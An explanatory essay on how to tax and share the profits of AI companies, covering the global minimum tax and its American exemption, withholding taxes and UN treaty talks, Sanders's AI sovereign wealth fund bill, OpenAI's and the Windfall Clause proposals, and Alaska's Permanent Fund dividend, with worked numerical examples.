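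*MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD paper on multinational enterprises, compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. The tax appears to have raised effective rates for the groups it covered, with little sign that they invested less or employed fewer people. But groups near the threshold are far smaller than Microsoft or Google. One year of data is also too little to test Albrecht's argument that capital taxes reduce wages gradually, as machines wear out and owners do not replace them.

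The exclusion for physical assets could matter more as AI spreads. A company with a $10 billion data centre can eventually exclude $500 million of profit a year from the top-up tax in that country, however few people work there. Countries can therefore still compete for data centres by offering low taxes. The January 2026 agreement also protects some tax incentives for companies with real activity in a country, as Göbel and Behrens explain in *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*.

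### The American exemption

The second Trump administration withdrew from the 2021 agreement. Republicans in Congress then drafted a "revenge tax" on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies, and in exchange Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent persuaded Congress to drop the tax, according to the trade newspaper Transport Topics. On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD's negotiating group accepted the exemption, which took effect for financial years starting on or after 1 January.

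Other countries can still charge American groups a domestic top-up tax, the law firm Weil explains in *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package*. In return, other countries got, among other things, a renewed commitment that these domestic taxes take priority, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. Ireland can therefore keep collecting its 15% from Apple and Microsoft.

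The exemption matters when an American group books profits in a country without a domestic top-up tax. If the group in the earlier example had an American parent, and the haven charged only its usual 5%, no other country could collect the missing $9.9 million under the global rules. The haven would again gain by undercutting its neighbours' tax rates, at least for American companies.

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which was the official reason for the exemption. But that tax applies to a company's foreign income as a whole. A company that makes $100 million in a country with a 25% tax and $100 million in a haven with a 5% tax pays an average of 15%, so it would generally owe nothing more. Under the global rules, it would owe a top-up on the haven profits. A company with enough income in high-tax countries therefore still has a reason to use havens.

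### Countries that buy AI but host no AI companies

Most countries will import their AI. Suppose employers in one of them replace clerks who earn a total of $10 million a year with a foreign company's AI service that costs $4 million a year. If the clerks find no other work, they lose $10 million and the employers or their customers gain $6 million. The other $4 million leaves the country, so national income falls by that amount even though the employers have become more efficient. Less money would leave if the employers could do the same work with an open-weight model on local computers.

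The government loses tax on the wages and has several ways to replace it:

- *Value-added tax* applies to AI subscriptions that consumers buy from abroad. Businesses can usually reclaim it, so it raises little from employers that replace workers.
- *Corporate income tax* normally applies to a foreign company only if it has an office or staff in the country, and a company can sell AI over the internet without either.
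- *A digital services tax* is a charge on a foreign company's revenue from local users. Existing ones mostly cover advertising and online platforms, so a legislature might have to extend them to AI.
- *A withholding tax* requires the local buyer to keep back part of each payment and hand it to the government.

The United Nations' *Secretariat Note on Taxation of the Digitalized and Globalized Economy* (2025) describes withholding taxes as simple to administer and hard to avoid by shifting profits. The UN's model tax treaty allows them on payments for digital services. It also offers an alternative that lets the buying country tax 30% of a company's profit on local sales, calculated by applying its overall profit margin to those sales.

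The table applies these taxes to the clerks' case. It assumes a 20% tax on wages, a 25% tax on profits and an AI company with a profit margin of 30%. The employers keep the whole saving as profit.

| Source of revenue for the buying country | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tax on the clerks' wages, before AI | $2,000,000 |
| Tax on the employers' extra profit, after AI | $1,500,000 |
| 10% withholding tax on the AI payments | $400,000 |
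| UN profit method, as an alternative to withholding | $90,000 |
| Global minimum tax on the AI company | $0 |

The withholding tax recovers almost all of what the government lost, but the AI company might respond by raising its price, and local employers would then bear the tax. The profit method recovers much less, and it would raise nothing from an AI company that was still making losses. The minimum tax raises nothing because the company books its profit elsewhere and has no staff or equipment in the buying country.

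Tax treaties often rule out a withholding tax, the more productive option. The OECD's model treaty, unlike the UN's, does not let a country tax services that a foreign company performs outside that country. More than 80% of the world's trade in services is between countries that have a tax treaty with each other, according to *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross border services* from the ICTD, a research centre on tax and development. Low-income countries have few treaties, which cover only 11% of their service imports, so most of these countries are freer to impose a withholding tax.

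### The United Nations talks

Developing countries have long complained that rich countries dominate tax negotiations at the OECD. Since 2025 a UN committee has been negotiating a convention on tax cooperation, with one protocol on services sold across borders and another on settling disputes. The draft services protocol, published in July 2026, would let the buyer's country tax automated digital services even if the seller had no presence there. It defines these as services provided over the internet with minimal human involvement and lists cloud computing as an example, according to the accounting firm EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). AI models sold online would probably qualify.

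The drafters have left the maximum tax rates blank and have not settled how the protocol would affect existing treaties. If the protocol applied only between countries without a treaty, it would cover less than a fifth of trade in services. ICTD also points out that the maximum rates would apply to digital services taxes, so some countries could lose taxing rights by signing. But the seller's home country would have to give credit for the tax, which would make sellers less likely to pass it on to their customers.

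The committee is meeting in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026. It plans three more sessions before it submits final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to Bajpai's *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (2026). The revised convention of 16 November still leaves several of the most important questions open, as the Center for Economic and Social Rights notes in *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. In Nairobi, African countries proposed requiring governments to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices; under the draft, they would only have to cooperate and "explore" such measures. Mexico and several European countries opposed the change, according to *UN tax convention* by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group.

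The draft UN tax convention has an article on taxing very rich people, who can also emigrate to avoid tax. But Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, complains in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that the article does not yet commit governments to anything workable, and that the draft lacks a global register of assets. A worldwide wealth tax would need something like that register. The United States has left the talks.

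### What happens if one country goes alone

In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024), Benzell and Ye modelled the world economy as 17 regions between which capital can move. In their main scenario, AI speeds up automation tenfold, and capital's share of American income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. They then simulated a basic income of $5,000 a year for every American and compared ways to pay for it.

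A progressive income tax or a value-added tax made the lowest-earning 76% of Americans considerably better off and reduced output in 2050 by only 2% to 3%. When the United States alone raised its corporate tax, businesses moved abroad, the tax base shrank, and every group ended up worse off, including the people the payment was meant to help. Rates also had to be extraordinarily high, because corporate profits were a small tax base compared with wages or consumption. Benzell and Ye note that the corporate tax would be more attractive if countries raised it together, and cite the global minimum tax as an attempt to do so.

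This result supports Korinek and Lockwood's preference for taxing consumption, since customers are much less likely than factories to move abroad. It also shows why the American exemption harms other countries beyond the revenue they lose. A weaker minimum tax makes it riskier for any one of them to raise its own corporate tax.

In the model, capital also leaves some countries even when taxes do not rise. Automation is most profitable where labour is expensive and capital is cheap, so investors move their money to places like the United States, and interest rates rise everywhere. China does not adopt the most advanced technology until 2046, and growth slows in the regions that fall behind. If the capital share were even higher, at 90% or more, Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa could not at first afford their planned welfare payments. This part of the model looks less convincing now that a firm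 in a poor country can subscribe to AI without building a data centre. Such a firm would not fall behind, but its subscription payments would go abroad, as in the clerks' case.

### Coordination, and how far it goes

More than fifty countries have passed the minimum tax into law, including havens that used to charge companies little or nothing. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, called the January package "a landmark decision in international tax co-operation" in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, are more critical but still prefer the compromise to abandoning the tax. The rules for collecting the top-up are an achievement, because a haven that refuses to join now loses revenue instead of gaining an advantage.

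The opposite reading is that the tax binds every country except the one that matters most. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and it won its exemption by threatening to tax other countries' investors. *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) also describes companies restructuring to get around the rules. Congress could tax American AI companies on their profits wherever they book them, but the revenue would go to the American treasury, and the countries where the clerks lost their jobs would have no claim to it.

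The pessimistic reading is more convincing for a worldwide tax on capital. If a company earns 8% a year on its capital, a 15% tax on its profit costs it 1.2% of that capital. Trammell and Patel's proposal would need much higher rates on the largest fortunes to keep them from growing faster than the rest. A country that stays out of a 15% tax can save a company at most 15% of its profits. With a 50% tax it could save the company up to half, so such an agreement would be harder to hold together than the current one, which the United States has already left.

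## The bill to put half of each large AI company in a public fund

A company's profits belong to its shareholders, so a state that held shares would own part of the profits even if the company booked them in a tax haven. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on 18 June as S. 4825, would give the American public half of every large AI company through a 50% tax paid in shares. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the budget or to citizens.

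Sanders took the idea from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who defend it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They argue that the wealth of technology companies is in their shares, so a state that collects taxes only in cash misses most of it. Unlike California's wealth tax, a tax paid in shares would not require owners to raise cash, or officials to estimate a private company's value to work out what it owed.

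### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This figure is gross receipts, or sales before costs, so companies that lose money would pay too. The Act covers four kinds of business:

- *AI services:* developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the Treasury would update every year
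- *AI data centres:* sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and other large sites with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs
- *AI computing infrastructure:* chips, computers, storage and network equipment for those uses
- *Advanced robotics:* researching or making machines that use AI to work at least partly on their own.

Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell would all have to pay the tax, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of "AI companies" among the plan's practical problems. Yet the tax would not apply to most employers that use AI to replace staff. An insurer that bought AI to replace its claims department would keep the whole saving. Casar's token tax has a similar gap.

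A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them. The AI company could not own, belong to, lend to or share directors with a company in another line of business. Google, for example, would have to turn its AI business into a separate company, although its search engine relies on the same models. If the separation took longer than 90 days, the tax would be due anyway.

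### Why every owner's stake is halved

The Act requires companies to pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares cannot meet the requirement by creating 50 more, because the fund would then own 50 out of 150, or a third. If N is the number of existing shares and n the number of new ones, the fund owns half when

n / (N + n) = 1/2, which gives n = N.

The company therefore has to issue 100 new shares, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out. Someone who owned 10 of the original 100 shares still has 10, but there are now 200, so her stake falls from 10% to 5%. If the company is worth $100 billion, she loses $5 billion. The founder in the earlier example, who had the same stake, would have paid $500 million under the California tax.

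The fund would receive half of each class of shares. A founder who controlled 60% of the votes through special shares would keep 30%, and the fund would have 50%. The fund could then block a decision but could not pass one alone. In practice it would usually win, since it would need only one other shareholder on its side.

### Raising money after the tax

Sanders calls the tax one-time, but a company would have to give the fund another share for each new share it sold to an investor or gave to an employee.

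Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after paying the tax. It wants to spend $20 billion on a data centre that will add $30 billion to its value.

| Value of each group's stake | Existing private owners | New investors | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $100 billion | – | $100 billion |
| The company sells new shares | $95 billion | $20 billion | $115 billion |
| The company borrows the money | $105 billion | – | $105 billion |

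If the company sells shares, its existing private owners lose $5 billion on a data centre that is worth $10 billion more than it costs. They would break even only if it were worth $40 billion, twice its cost. The rule would therefore push companies that already take large risks to borrow more. Paying employees in shares would also cost private owners twice as much as paying them in cash.

This is worse for investment than the cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe, in which the government pays its part of the cost. Under the bill, the fund contributes nothing but gets half of what the new investors' money builds. An easy correction would be to let new shares reduce the fund's percentage along with everyone else's. Both the fund and the existing private owners would then gain $5 billion, and the fund would own about 46% of the company.

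Start-ups have a similar problem that would be harder to solve. Suppose investors put $100 million into a new AI company that has a one in ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. They can expect $150 million on average. If the company has to give up half its shares once it succeeds, they can expect only $75 million and will not invest. The threshold also gives a growing company a reason to stop growing. If a company is worth $2 billion and has AI sales just below $200 million, one more sale could push it over the threshold and cost its owners $1 billion.

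Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that shareholders would bear most of the tax and can afford to. That is plausible for existing companies, whose investors have already put in their money, but less so for future companies, because investors could put their money elsewhere. Phillip Magness, an economist quoted by The Center Square, expects companies to move abroad. The Act would still treat a company that moved as American in many cases, but it would be much harder to make a company founded in another country issue shares to the US Treasury.

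### Where $1,000 a year would come from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with shares worth $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The Act would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,045 per person by The Center Square's calculation. Reason's headline wrongly gives this yearly sum as a monthly one.

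The arithmetic is right, but the payment could easily be smaller. Congress could spend some of the money on health care, education or housing, which would reduce the direct payments. The estimate also assumes that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total and keep that value after the tax. Magness thinks the tax would lower their value. A 30% drop would reduce the payment to about $730.

The source of the cash is less clear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders said it would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. A company pays the same dividend on every share, so private shareholders would receive as much as the fund, and the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion.

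Many of the companies could not do that even if they made money. If investors value a company at 50 times its yearly profit, that profit can cover a payment of at most 2% of the company's value. If all the companies were valued this way and paid out all their profit, the fund would receive $140 billion, or about $420 per person, and the companies would have no profit left to invest. The fund could use its votes to demand larger dividends, but the companies would then have to borrow more or issue more shares.

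The fund could also sell shares. Roll Call reports that it would not be allowed to, but the Act's wording is only that payments do not require a sale. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that regular sales would use up the government's stake. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its half of each company would shrink to less than a quarter after 14 years. The payments could continue if share prices rose fast enough, but the fund would gradually lose its votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think that such a large stake would allow regular sales without loss of influence, but that could be true only for the first few years. They also suggest that the government could borrow against the shares, but it would have to pay interest.

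Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares and would owe nothing if they fell, and the Act bans using the fund for bailouts. But if the shares lost half their value, the payments to the public would eventually halve too. Even the full payment of $1,045 a year would replace very little of a lost wage. To pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same payout rate, the fund would need about $134 trillion, or 19 times its estimated starting value.

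### The commission and its votes

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The President would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress. Five seats would each require a different background: labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They could not hold shares in AI companies, and they could not work for one in the two years before or the five years after their service.

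The commission would cast the fund's votes and publish how it voted. It would also choose as many members of each company's board of directors as those votes could elect. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the company's profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

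Suppose a company could earn $2 billion from a tool that does the work of call centre staff. The fund's directors could oppose its release to protect jobs. If they blocked it, the fund and the private owners would each lose $1 billion. Reason sees this as a contradiction, since the fund needs profits to pay people. An owner can reasonably give up some profit for another goal, but the Act does not specify how much the fund should give up.

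Blocking the tool might not save the jobs, either. The call centre could buy a similar tool from a foreign company or run an open-weight model itself. Owning shares gives the public influence only over those companies, whereas a law can apply to everyone who sells or uses AI in the country.

Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions would be accountable to the public. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say it is modeled on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose design protects officials from political pressure. These aims conflict, because the rules that stop a president from dismissing commissioners also stop voters from removing them. The protection is also incomplete. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. A party that controlled Congress and the White House could therefore fill four seats with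 its own members and the others with sympathetic independents.

### The state as owner and regulator

Public ownership gives the government a reason to want AI companies to be profitable. If a safety rule reduced their value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and Congress would have $35 billion less to spend each year. Each person's payment would fall by only about $105. A worker worried about her job might gladly accept that loss, but officials who had to make up the $35 billion might be reluctant to adopt the rule.

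The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Center Square that technology executives would keep control and the government would only gain a conflict of interest. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* uses Norway as a warning. Norway's public fund, the largest in the world, holds large stakes in oil companies, but this does not seem to have made them greener, and dependence on income from them has made the government slower to act on climate change. S. 4825 would give the US fund much more power over each company, and its directors would have no duty to maximise profit, but the budget would still depend on that profit.

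The conflict extends to competition policy. In the earlier example of an AI monopoly, competition helped customers but eliminated the company's profit, half of which would have belonged to the fund. The American Action Forum also objects that the same commission would choose directors for rival companies. The Act bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the directors all had the same goals.

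In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that the government could not stay neutral if it owned AI companies, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, thinks the Act may give the government too little control. He sees influence over companies as the plan's main advantage and would add a "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions. If that were not enough, he would regulate AI companies like public utilities, whose prices and services American governments have supervised since the late nineteenth century. He also worries that if an AI company did great harm, voters might blame the government that owned half of it.

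Schneier would separate income from control by having the government tax AI companies and build a public AI model as an alternative to theirs. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, although a government that relied on an AI tax would still want AI companies to do well. The simplest change to the Act would be to make the fund's shares non-voting. But then private owners could decide never to pay a dividend, and the public would have to sell shares to get any money.

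### Tax or confiscation

The US Constitution bans the government from taking private property without just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that seizing half of a company's shares is plainly a taking, whatever Congress calls it. In his view, the plan differs from a tax because one of its main purposes is to gain control of the companies. If it counted as a tax, he says, the government could also take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights.

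Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. The case helps rebut the claim that a tax must be paid in money. It does much less to justify taking half of a company and half of its votes, which is what Somin objects to. Non-voting shares would weaken his argument about control, but not his argument about confiscation.

The two sides also disagree about who created the wealth. In *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, Gioino (2026) reports Cato's objection that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the public already owned. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on the writing, art and research of millions of people. Somin answers that almost everything, from houses to refrigerators, relies on knowledge that other people produced, and that anyone whose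 work a company used illegally should sue. Sanders's argument supports some form of sharing, but it does not explain why the share should be 50% or why only Americans should benefit when people all over the world wrote the text.

### Smaller stakes and voluntary promises

Roll Call reports that the Republican leadership in Congress is unlikely to let the bill pass, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in August. The general idea of a public stake in AI companies has wider support. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that President Trump said it would be "a beautiful thing". Gioino cites a count by Cato that Trump's administration already owned stakes in 20 companies. DeHaven, writing for the Cato Institute (2026), argues that these purchases opened the way for Sanders.

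OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his plan, according to Fortune (2026). The fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as in AI companies, so it would share in the insurer's savings, which S. 4825 would miss. It could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not say who would provide the money, but suggested that policymakers and AI companies should work that out together (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It also suggests higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income (Angelo, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, 2026).

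In July, Axios reported a more specific offer in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares and wanted other AI companies to do the same. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the others had indicated they would. Altman had earlier proposed taxing all companies above a certain value by having them give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their value each year.

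The table compares these plans as if each applied to the same $14 trillion of companies, their value never changed, and the fund paid out 5% a year without selling shares.

| Plan | How the public gets shares | Public stake | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | Tax on existing and later shares | 50% | $1,045 |
| OpenAI's offer, if all the companies joined | Voluntary gift | 5% | $105 |
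| Altman's tax, after one year | Yearly tax | 2.5% | $52 |
| Altman's tax, after ten years | Yearly tax | 22% | $467 |

Altman's tax would give the public half of the companies after 28 years. Because it would continue indefinitely, it could eventually take more from private owners than Sanders's bill would.

OpenAI has reason to prefer the small voluntary version, because a 5% gift would cost its shareholders a tenth of what S. 4825 would. Axios points out that the gift would also give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own lack of profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary deals a form of corruption, because the public may never learn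 what a company received in return. They also expect such deals to produce non-voting stakes that a later administration could give up.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI proposed an older, voluntary plan, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. A company that adopted it would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large, for example more than 1% of the world's output, or over $1 trillion a year. The promise costs little while nobody knows which company, if any, will reach that level, and the money could go to people in every country. But if ten companies each made half that profit, none would owe anything, and it might be hard to enforce the promise against a company that had become so powerful.

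*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies hand over 1% to 5% of their shares in return for major public research grants, computing power or government contracts. A company could keep its shares by declining the support, which would weaken Somin's argument about confiscation. But the public stakes would be small, and companies that needed no support would contribute nothing.

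Syed and colleagues connect their fund to universal basic capital, the idea that every citizen should own a share of the country's productive assets. This is close to the property-owning democracy that Meade described in 1964. A government could put the shares in a common fund or in an account for each person. Divided equally, $7 trillion would give every American shares worth about $21,000. People with their own accounts could sell their shares to retrain or start a business, and politicians would find those shares harder to take back than shares in a common fund. But someone who sold her shares during a long spell of unemployment would get no more income from them, and children born later would need new shares from somewhere. A common fund can keep paying people in both situations, as long as each new government leaves enough money in it.

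## Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has had a common fund for fifty years and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million in the 1970s. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which saves part of the oil money for later generations.

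### From royalties to a cheque

At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income must go into the fund. The state can invest this principal but cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. Realised profits from the investments go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority.

The fund was worth $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to its manager, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC, 2026). The principal and its unrealised gains made up $73.8 billion, and the earnings reserve held the other $18.1 billion. A month later the total was $87.9 billion, according to APFC's *Committed to Alaskans*. The difference roughly matches the $4.0 billion the state had set aside for its yearly withdrawal. Oil now adds little to the fund directly. In the year to June, royalties brought in $535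 million, while investments made $10.1 billion.

The first plan for a dividend, in 1980, would have paid long-standing residents more than newcomers. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated equal protection, so everyone who qualifies gets the same amount, including children. The legislature wrote a formula into state law, which Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, sets out. With I₁ to I₅ for the fund's net income in each of the last five years and N for the number of eligible residents, the dividend is

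D = ½ × 0.21 × (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄ + I₅) / N.

If the fund makes $4.5 billion a year for five years and 650,000 people qualify, each receives about $3,635. One year without income would lower the dividend by a fifth.

The dividend formula is still law, but since 2017 legislators have been free to ignore it, and they choose an amount each year. A 2018 law limits the state's yearly withdrawal to about 5% of the fund's average value over five years, but does not specify how to split the money between residents and the state budget.

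| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

The figures for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include extra payments for energy costs. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people were due a $1,000 dividend and $200 for energy, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). KSTK (2026) explains that legislators added the $200 because the war between the United States and Iran had pushed up oil prices and state revenue. Sorrell (2025) reports in *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD* that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

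### Did people stop working?

Since nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, researchers cannot compare those who receive it with neighbours who do not. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in its employment rate, industries, and the age and education of its people. To study employment, they combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. The gap between the real and the synthetic Alaska after 1982 is an estimate of the dividend's effect.

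Between 1982 and 2014, the share of people with a job was on average only 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the mixture of other states used for comparison. To see how often such a gap arises by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times, mostly for states and years in which no dividend had begun. About 94% of these comparisons produced a larger gap. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with any effect from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3.

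Part-time work did increase, by 1.8 percentage points from about 10% of the population before the dividend, with the largest rise among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, and others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs. This finding is less secure than the one on employment. When Jones and Marinescu used the same mixture of states for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, while employment appeared to go up.

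Studies of lottery winners suggest that a payment of this size should lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think spending of the dividend offset much of that. If Alaskans spend half of an average dividend of $1,495, and 69% of that stays in the state, each person adds about $516 to local demand. If every $100,000 of spending creates 1.9 jobs, the dividend creates about one job per 100 residents, which leaves a predicted fall of 0.7 points. Employment held up better in shops, restaurants and construction, which depend on local customers, than in industries that sell elsewhere. That fits the explanation, but the synthetic Alaska matched the real one poorly in these comparisons.

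The result is good evidence that a small permanent payment does not make large numbers of people stop working. It is weaker evidence about the effects of an income people could live on, since the average household received about $3,900 a year. The explanation also depends on businesses hiring people when they have more customers, which they would have less reason to do if machines could do the work.

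### Poverty and inequality

In 2016 the economists Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year above the federal poverty line. Berman later found that it reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from about 28% to 22%. Such calculations subtract the dividend from people's incomes and assume that they would have earned the same without it. This is reasonable because the dividend has almost no effect on employment.

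An equal payment to everybody also lowers income inequality, if nothing else changes. With average income μ and a dividend D, the Gini coefficient falls from G to

G × μ / (μ + D).

If average income is $40,000 and the Gini coefficient is 0.42, a $1,000 dividend for everyone lowers the Gini to 0.41, and a $3,650 dividend lowers it to 0.385. Yet Kozminski and Baek reported in 2017 that, over several decades in Alaska, higher dividends went together with more inequality. The cheques themselves are unlikely to be the cause. Dividends are high after good years for investments, when shareholders also do well, and it is hard to separate the two effects with data from a single state. The evidence on poverty is stronger because it uses the incomes of individual households.

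### How the dividend lost its protection

From 1982 the legislature voted every year to move money from the earnings reserve to the dividend. In 2016, with oil revenue down and the state budget deep in deficit, it approved an estimated $1.362 billion, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that, which cut the dividend to $1,022. He said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

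State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution bans dedicated revenues, state income that the law reserves in advance for one purpose, but the 1976 amendment made an exception for the fund. The amendment also directed the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that these words let the legislature reserve income for the dividend permanently, beyond the reach of a veto.

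The state supreme court disagreed in 2017. Justice Winfree wrote that the exception covered money going into the fund but not money coming out. He found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to allow more. The state's founders had called dedicated revenues "a fiscal evil" because they take spending decisions away from elected officials. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

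It now does so every spring. The Peninsula Clarion reported that in 2024 the House planned to pay about $2,275, including energy relief, but residents got $1,702. The table shows the choices for 2026, using costs from Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. The last column compares each cost with the $4.0 billion withdrawal, and the second row is calculated from the others.

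| Dividend in 2026, without energy relief | Per person | Cost | Part of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula, as the governor proposed | $3,650 | $2.4 billion | 60% |
| Half of the withdrawal | about $3,000 | $2.0 billion | 50% |
| House | $1,500 | $992 million | 25% |
| Senate and final budget | $1,000 | $674 million | 17% |

The governor's version had a deficit of $1.5 billion, which would have used up more than half of a separate budget reserve. The withdrawal from the Permanent Fund supplies over 60% of the state's general-purpose budget, according to *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (Smith, 2026). Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so reducing the dividend is the easiest way to pay for schools or health care.

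Cutting the dividend resembles taxing every resident the same amount. With a $1,000 dividend, a family of four receives $10,600 less than under the old formula, which is 26.5% of a $40,000 income and 2.7% of a $400,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that the cuts spare high earners, oil companies and people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere from paying for the state's government. He campaigns for a larger dividend, but the arithmetic supports his view of who bears the cost. A full account would also include who benefits from state services, since the poorer family may depend more on public schools and health care.

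### Why the capital was safer

In 2016 the governor could halve the dividend alone, and overriding that decision would have taken three-quarters of the legislature. A bare majority of each chamber, 21 of 40 representatives and 11 of 20 senators, can also pass a budget with a low dividend. Spending the principal would require the votes of 27 representatives and 14 senators, followed by the approval of a majority of voters.

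In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaska's voters rejected a plan to use some of the fund's earnings for state government. The dividend probably helped protect the fund, because it gave every resident a reason to care what happened to it. But that support no longer protected the dividend itself once the legislature could cut it without touching the principal.

The protection of the principal is also incomplete because it covers a sum in dollars, and inflation erodes its value unless legislators add money from the earnings reserve. They did not do so last year, when APFC put the amount needed at $1.5 billion. That money is still in the fund, but in the earnings reserve, which a simple majority can spend.

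The withdrawal may also be too large. With inflation at 3%, a fund that pays out 5% a year needs to earn about 8% to keep its purchasing power, not counting new royalties. The fund earned 6.27% a year over the five years to July 2026, according to APFC. At that rate, it would lose about 1.7% of its purchasing power each year.

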